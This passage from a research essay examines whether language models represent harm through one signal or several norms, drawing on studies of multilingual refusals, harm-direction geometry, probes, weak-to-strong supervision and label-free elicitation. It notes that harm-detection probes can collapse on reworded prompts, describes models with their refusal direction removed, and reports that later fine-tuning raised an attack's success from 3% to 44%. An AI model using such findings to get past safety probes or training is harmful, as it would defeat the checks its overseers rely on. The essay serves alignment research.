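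These results do not show that the models apply different norms in different languages. The questions were translations, and the researchers used the same test of harmfulness for every language, so they could not have detected a norm that one culture holds and another lacks. The cultures behind the languages are also the same for every model, so the differences between models must come from how developers built or trained them. Uneven training is a plausible cause, but Upadhyaya and Sikdar could not determine whether the training data, the safety training or the models' architecture was responsible.

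The refusals Zhang and colleagues measured also vary with language in ways that cultural norms do not explain well. GPT and Claude models were generally safer in English than in other languages, while Grok and DeepSeek models were generally less safe in English. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22% of the English prompts and 12% of the Bengali ones. The largest gaps between languages on particular prompts were mostly in theft, property crime and weapons, and the gaps were smaller for discrimination. If cultural norms were responsible, we might expect larger gaps on subjects such as religion and sexuality, where human raters from different cultures disagreed.

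Some gaps came from translation errors, such as one that turned a request about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali also examined 30 well-translated prompts with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of these mentioned American racial slurs or social security numbers, and others sounded less threatening or less specific in translation. Such prompts can mean less to a Thai reader than to an American one even if both condemn the same acts. To test norms, researchers would need to write requests in each language about acts that people judge differently from place to place, and check whether the model's judgements vary with theirs.

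## Whether differences in norms explain differences in geometry

Step 3 of the argument, the mirroring assumption, links norms to activations. Without it, the fact that people judge harm by several norms would not imply that a model has several harm directions, and several directions would not be evidence of several norms.

### Many norms with one signal, one criterion with many

A very simple network could break this link. Suppose it scores each request from 0 to 1 for bodily danger, breach of privacy and unfairness, and a later layer computes

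disallowed = max(danger, privacy, unfairness).

The network applies three norms, but a probe on the later layer would find one direction. A single criterion can also have more than one direction, since Vicidomini and Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions vary even among factual statements.

Real models partly resemble the first network. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) gave 14 models pairs of short phrases to complete. The phrases in each pair differed by one to three tokens. In moral pairs, one phrase was morally worse, such as mocking a crying child instead of comforting one. In other normative pairs, one phrase was worse by a standard of prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 whose ratings matched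 their intentions.

The researchers had already used separate moral examples to find ten attention heads in each model that changed its moral verdicts. These heads accounted for the same share of the effect for moral pairs as for other normative pairs when the prompt ended in "is morally" (a ratio of 1.00), and nearly the same share when it ended in "is" (0.90). Removing the heads' output weakened the preference for the better version by a fifth to a quarter for both kinds of pair.

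The models nevertheless represented which standard applied. When the prompt asked what a phrase was "a matter of", they ranked the annotators' standard first 81% to 92% of the time. This information had little influence on the verdict. In seven of the eight models tested, removing or swapping the direction for the moral standard weakened moral verdicts by only 2% to 11%. A researcher who measures only verdicts in these models will find one signal and miss the several that represent standards.

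The shared heads may not be specific to norms, because they also affected phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person. But the result still shows that step 3 is not valid as it stands. Training reinforces any distinction that helps a network predict text or labels. People write about malware and about ethnic groups in different words and on different websites, so separating the two helps a network make predictions whether or not they fall under different norms.

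### Rival explanations of scattered harm directions

At least five other things could make harm directions differ between categories. Each makes a prediction that normative heterogeneity does not.

| Source of the differences | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Topic | Requests that break one norm in different subjects diverge as much as requests that break different norms |
| Contrast prompts | Cosines change when researchers replace the harmless prompts and keep the harmful ones |
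| Policy-based categories | Differences follow developers' lists and shrink when researchers regroup the same requests by norm |
| Safety training | Differences are absent before safety training, or vary between developers |
| Similarity measure | Directions have low cosines, but probes still transfer |

Topic is hard to rule out as an explanation because probes rely heavily on wording. *False Sense of Security* (2025) took probes trained to detect malicious prompts and tested them on cleaned prompts, which control for stock phrasing and trigger words. In one test, accuracy fell from 100% to 27.5%. If a malware probe mostly detects the vocabulary of malware, its direction will differ from a hate speech probe's for reasons unrelated to norms.

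Some evidence suggests that the geometry depends on more than topic. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiment with moral dilemmas, the directions for kinds of dilemma that shared a foundation, such as care against fairness and care against loyalty, had an average cosine of 0.27, compared with 0.20 for kinds that shared none. However, dilemmas about care may also share a topic, such as patients and nurses.

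The choice of contrast prompts can bias the result either way. A shared set of harmless prompts makes directions look alike, as earlier experiments showed. Separate harmless prompts for each category can make the directions look too different if the prompts are imperfectly matched, as with the cannabis and the tomatoes, because each direction then contains a topic that the others lack. Differences in punctuation can also matter. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, noticed that the prompts in one popular harmful collection all end in a full stop, while those in a popular harmless collection usually do not. A classifier using only punctuation could separate them almost perfectly.

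If categories differed only because developers restrict different things, a model's harm judgements should closely match its refusals. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* found some large mismatches. In Qwen2.5 7B, the hate residual greatly increased judgements that harmless instructions could cause harm, but made the model refuse only 1.0% of them. The residual for illegal activity had little effect on judgements but made the model refuse 7.1% of the instructions. The three models also differed more in which residuals caused refusal (rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.80) than in which ones carried harm. Policy and safety training therefore seem to explain refusals better than they explain harm judgements, although the three developers may have had similar policies.

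Safety training changes the directions. Llorente-Saguer compared small models from four families in three versions: the base model, the version trained to follow instructions, and a version with the refusal direction removed. Harmful prompts were about equally easy to detect in all three, with AUROCs within 0.03 of each other in every family. Between the base and instruction-trained versions, the harm direction turned by 17 to 39 degrees in three families and by 73 degrees in Gemma 3. Recognition of harm thus does not depend on safety training, though the harm direction can. Each direction pooled the categories of harm, so these results don't show how training affects the differences between categories. Maruyama and Pace followed the categories separately and found that the order of the categories was in place very early in training.

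The way researchers read an activation can change a harm direction more than the category of harm does. Llorente-Saguer read the same layer in two ways on the same prompts, taking either the largest value of each entry across the prompt's tokens or only the last token's values. The resulting harm directions had a cosine of 0.3 (about 73 degrees apart), whereas Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of 0.6 between hate and other categories of harm. Each of Llorente-Saguer's directions still separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.91 under the other reading.

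### A prediction specific to norms

If differences in norms cause differences in direction, contested categories should lie further from the rest than agreed ones, even after researchers control for topic. The distance should also grow with human disagreement. For each category c, researchers could fit

1 − cos(c) = a + b·D(c) + k·T(c) + error.

Here cos(c) is the cosine between category c's harm direction and the general harm direction computed from the other categories. D(c) is how much people disagree about which norm applies, excluding disagreement over facts and thresholds. T(c) is how far harmless prompts on the category's topic lie from harmless prompts on other topics. If normative heterogeneity explains the geometry, b should be positive. The five rival explanations don't predict this unless their causes happen to be stronger in contested categories.

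Noise could also produce a false positive. Contested requests are often borderline, so the model may represent their harmfulness weakly, and a weak signal gives a less reliable direction. If r₁ and r₂ are the cosines between directions from independent halves of each category's prompts, then a direction from one half of each category will show a cosine of roughly

observed cosine = true cosine × √(r₁·r₂).

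A contested category could look separate just because its direction is poorly measured. For example, if two directions have a true cosine of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their observed cosine is 0.40.

The small number of categories is another obstacle. With the 11 categories of CatQA, a simple correlation between disagreement and distance would have to exceed about 0.6 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.27 for 55 subcategories. No study seems to have measured both disagreement and distance for the same requests.

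### A matched experiment on truth and harm

A fair comparison would use the same models, equally broad sets of domains and the same number of prompts. It would also use the same topics in every domain, so that topic and norm could vary independently.

| | Truth | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Five domains | Facts, arithmetic, law, fiction, ethics | Bodily safety, privacy, fairness, sexual propriety, property |
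| Five topics | Medicine, money, family, work, travel | The same five |
| Example about medicine | Two 50 mg tablets contain 100 mg (or 200 mg) | A nurse shows a patient's file to a neighbour (or to the surgeon) |
| Pairs | 40 per combination of domain and topic, 1,000 in all | The same |

Each combination gives one direction, so there are 25 for truth and 25 for harm. Let A be the average cosine between directions with the same domain but different topics, and B the average between directions with the same topic but different domains. If topic explains the geometry, B should be larger than A. If norms explain it, A should be larger than B for harm. The whole argument also requires A − B to be larger for harm than for truth. For example, harm might have A = 0.6 and B = 0.3, while truth has 0.6 for both.

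Researchers should repeat the measurement in early and late layers, because models may combine separate norms into a single signal in later layers, and in models before and after safety training. They should also correct for noise and test transfer directly, because low cosines alone are weak evidence. Some combinations, such as sexual propriety and money, would be hard to write without bringing in a second norm.

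The closest existing study is Reblitz-Richardson's comparison of six moral foundations with six unrelated properties. The foundations had a modest part in common, which also appeared in a model with about five times as many parameters, where the average cosine between foundations was 0.19 to 0.24, depending on the layer. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped moral sentences by the similarity of their activations instead of by label, the groups barely matched the foundations. The best layer scored 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The foundations are therefore easy to find with labels, but the model's activations do not cluster by foundation.

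That study did not include several domains of truth. Ying and colleagues did, with about 1,200 statements in each of four domains and 4,000 in ethics, but they did not study domains of harm. Most pairs of truth probes had cosines near zero, while the moral foundations averaged 0.26, so a naive comparison would make morality look more unified than truth, contrary to the argument. But the models, probes and prompts all differed, and the truth probes transferred well despite their low cosines, so the comparison mainly shows why a matched experiment is necessary. That experiment need not take much compute, since Reblitz-Richardson ran every experiment on one laptop.

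### Random errors and errors that follow a norm

The number of norms matters for weak labels even if the geometry has other causes. Suppose developers want a model to judge 1,000 requests by both bodily safety and privacy, and two supervisors each label 90% of the requests correctly. One knows both norms but flips 10% of the labels at random. The other makes no random errors but sees nothing wrong with violating privacy.

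| Requests | Number | Intended label | Labelled harmful by the careless supervisor | Labelled harmful by the supervisor who ignores privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threaten bodily safety | 400 | Harmful | 90% | 100% |
| Violate privacy | 100 | Harmful | 90% | 0% |
| Do neither | 500 | Harmless | 10% | 0% |

A capable student can tell the three kinds of request apart and learns the most common label for each. From the careless supervisor it learns all three correctly, so its accuracy rises to 100%. From the other supervisor it learns that privacy violations are harmless, so its accuracy stays at 90%. More labels from that supervisor would only make the student more confident in this mistake.

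A less capable student might do better. If it cannot distinguish threats to safety from violations of privacy, it sees 500 similar requests, 80% of which the second supervisor labels harmful, so it learns to call them all harmful, which is correct. The capable student can copy the supervisor's blind spot only because it can represent privacy separately.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved a general version of this point for students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. Such a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, two situations differ only in whether most of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent. The supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both, but the student's error is 3 when most of the supervisors' error lies outside and 6 when it doesn't. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong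 Generalization* (2025) narrows the damaging errors to those involving features that the strong model represents well and the weak one does not, as when the supervisor has no concept of privacy and the student has a good one. Large language models learn in more complicated ways than these theories assume, but *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) similarly finds that training on biased weak labels does not in general approach the intended target as data accumulate.

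Comparing supervisors does not solve the problem, because Li and Cai show that disagreements between supervisors reveal how their errors differ but not which errors they share. They also construct two possible targets that fit the same unlabelled data. Training on the first supervisor's labels makes the student worse than that supervisor on one target and better on the other, and finding out which target is real requires some correct labels. But which labels are correct depends on the choice of norm. By the norm of the supervisor who ignores privacy, the capable student is already 100% accurate. If 60% of annotators hold this norm and 40% object to privacy violations, a student that learns the most common label will call the violations harmless. If the proportions were reversed, it would call them harmful, although no fact about the requests would have changed. Averaging over more annotators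 removes individual mistakes, but the student still learns the larger group's norm.

### Weak supervision of harmlessness

Jeon and colleagues tested a case in which the supervisor had learned a different norm. They trained small models on people's preferences for helpful answers, had them judge which answers were more harmless, and trained a larger model on these choices. The two standards can conflict, since full instructions for picking a neighbour's lock are the most helpful answer to someone who asks for them but could enable harm. Their method learns how much to rely on each small model, starting with examples on which all the small models agree. Across their preference tasks, it improved on the best alternative by 33%.

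This is encouraging, but learning which supervisors to trust helps most when they fail in different ways. In the basic version of the method, the supervisors are weak models that differ only in their random starting points. They are all trained on the same helpfulness data, so they may agree most strongly where they share its bias. GPT-4o judged the final answers, so the result also depends on that model's norm of harmlessness.

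*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes experiments with less of a mismatch. The researchers trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 4,000 harmlessness comparisons, used them to label another 4,000 for training larger models in the same families, and kept 4,000 more for testing. Each comparison has one preferred and one rejected answer, whichever norm is at stake. Such data can show whether a larger model recovers the pooled label, but not whether it has lost one of the norms.

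Labels for one kind of harm can partly make up for missing labels in another. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) used preference training on three models, with pairs of safe and unsafe answers about cybercrime, physical harm or toxicity. Training on one domain often made the models safer in general, but two simple methods that add a direction to the activations transferred little to other domains. Preference training may therefore use something common to different harms that is more than a single direction. However, missing labels are easier to make up for than systematically wrong ones, which teach the model an exception. Further training on ordinary instructions also weakened the safety training, raising the success rate of one standard attack from 3% to 44%.

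### Methods without labels

Another approach avoids the supervisor's errors by not using the supervisor's labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. An assistant trained this way from Claude 4 Sonnet performed about as well as one trained with human supervision.

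Consistency is a better guide to truth than to harm. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a rule that forbids revealing any home address and a rule that permits it can each be applied consistently, so consistency is not enough to choose between them. If the algorithm selects one, the choice must come from what the model has learned to predict most easily.

Such methods can also pick out the wrong property. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested label-free methods and methods trained on labels from much easier tasks. Most methods sorted PolitiFact statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness, so truth was not always the most prominent signal. On online comments, they tended to detect toxicity even when the prompt asked about a different feature,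 such as sexual explicitness. A label-free search for "harm" could therefore find a single signal for toxicity and miss violations that contain no toxic language, such as a leaked address.

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, AAAI 2026) tested 16 models with up to nine billion parameters on matched safe and harmful statements. One dataset had 622 pairs, some reworded and others negated, and another had 625 pairs that differed by the word "not". The researchers made two versions of each statement, one with "Yes" added and one with "No", and trained a probe to give the two versions confident and opposite scores, without using labels for which statements were harmful.

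In models with at least two billion parameters, it separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of layers, compared with 1.6% of layers in smaller models. The researchers also computed a contradiction index for each pair,

CI = p(safe, Yes)·p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No)·p(harmful, No),

where p is the probe's score. The index is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. If it scores the two "Yes" versions 0.92 and 0.14, and each "No" version is the complement, the index is 0.20. At 0.85 and 0.88, it is 0.77. In the larger models, replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed the index by 0.32 on average, while the type of pair changed it by only 0.07. The probe was therefore responding to what "not" means and not just to the presence of an extra word.

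The probe may have been detecting falsehood rather than harm. A typical harmful statement was that women are too emotional to lead, and its safe partner was that women are effective leaders in many fields. The harmful statement is also false, and adding "Yes" or "No" to a statement means judging whether it is correct, so a probe for truth alone could produce the same separation. To distinguish harm from falsehood, researchers would need statements that are true but harmful to reveal, such as a person's real home address, and statements that are false but harmless, such as that sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. A truth probe would group the address with correct sums, while a harm probe would group it with harmful statements like the one about women.
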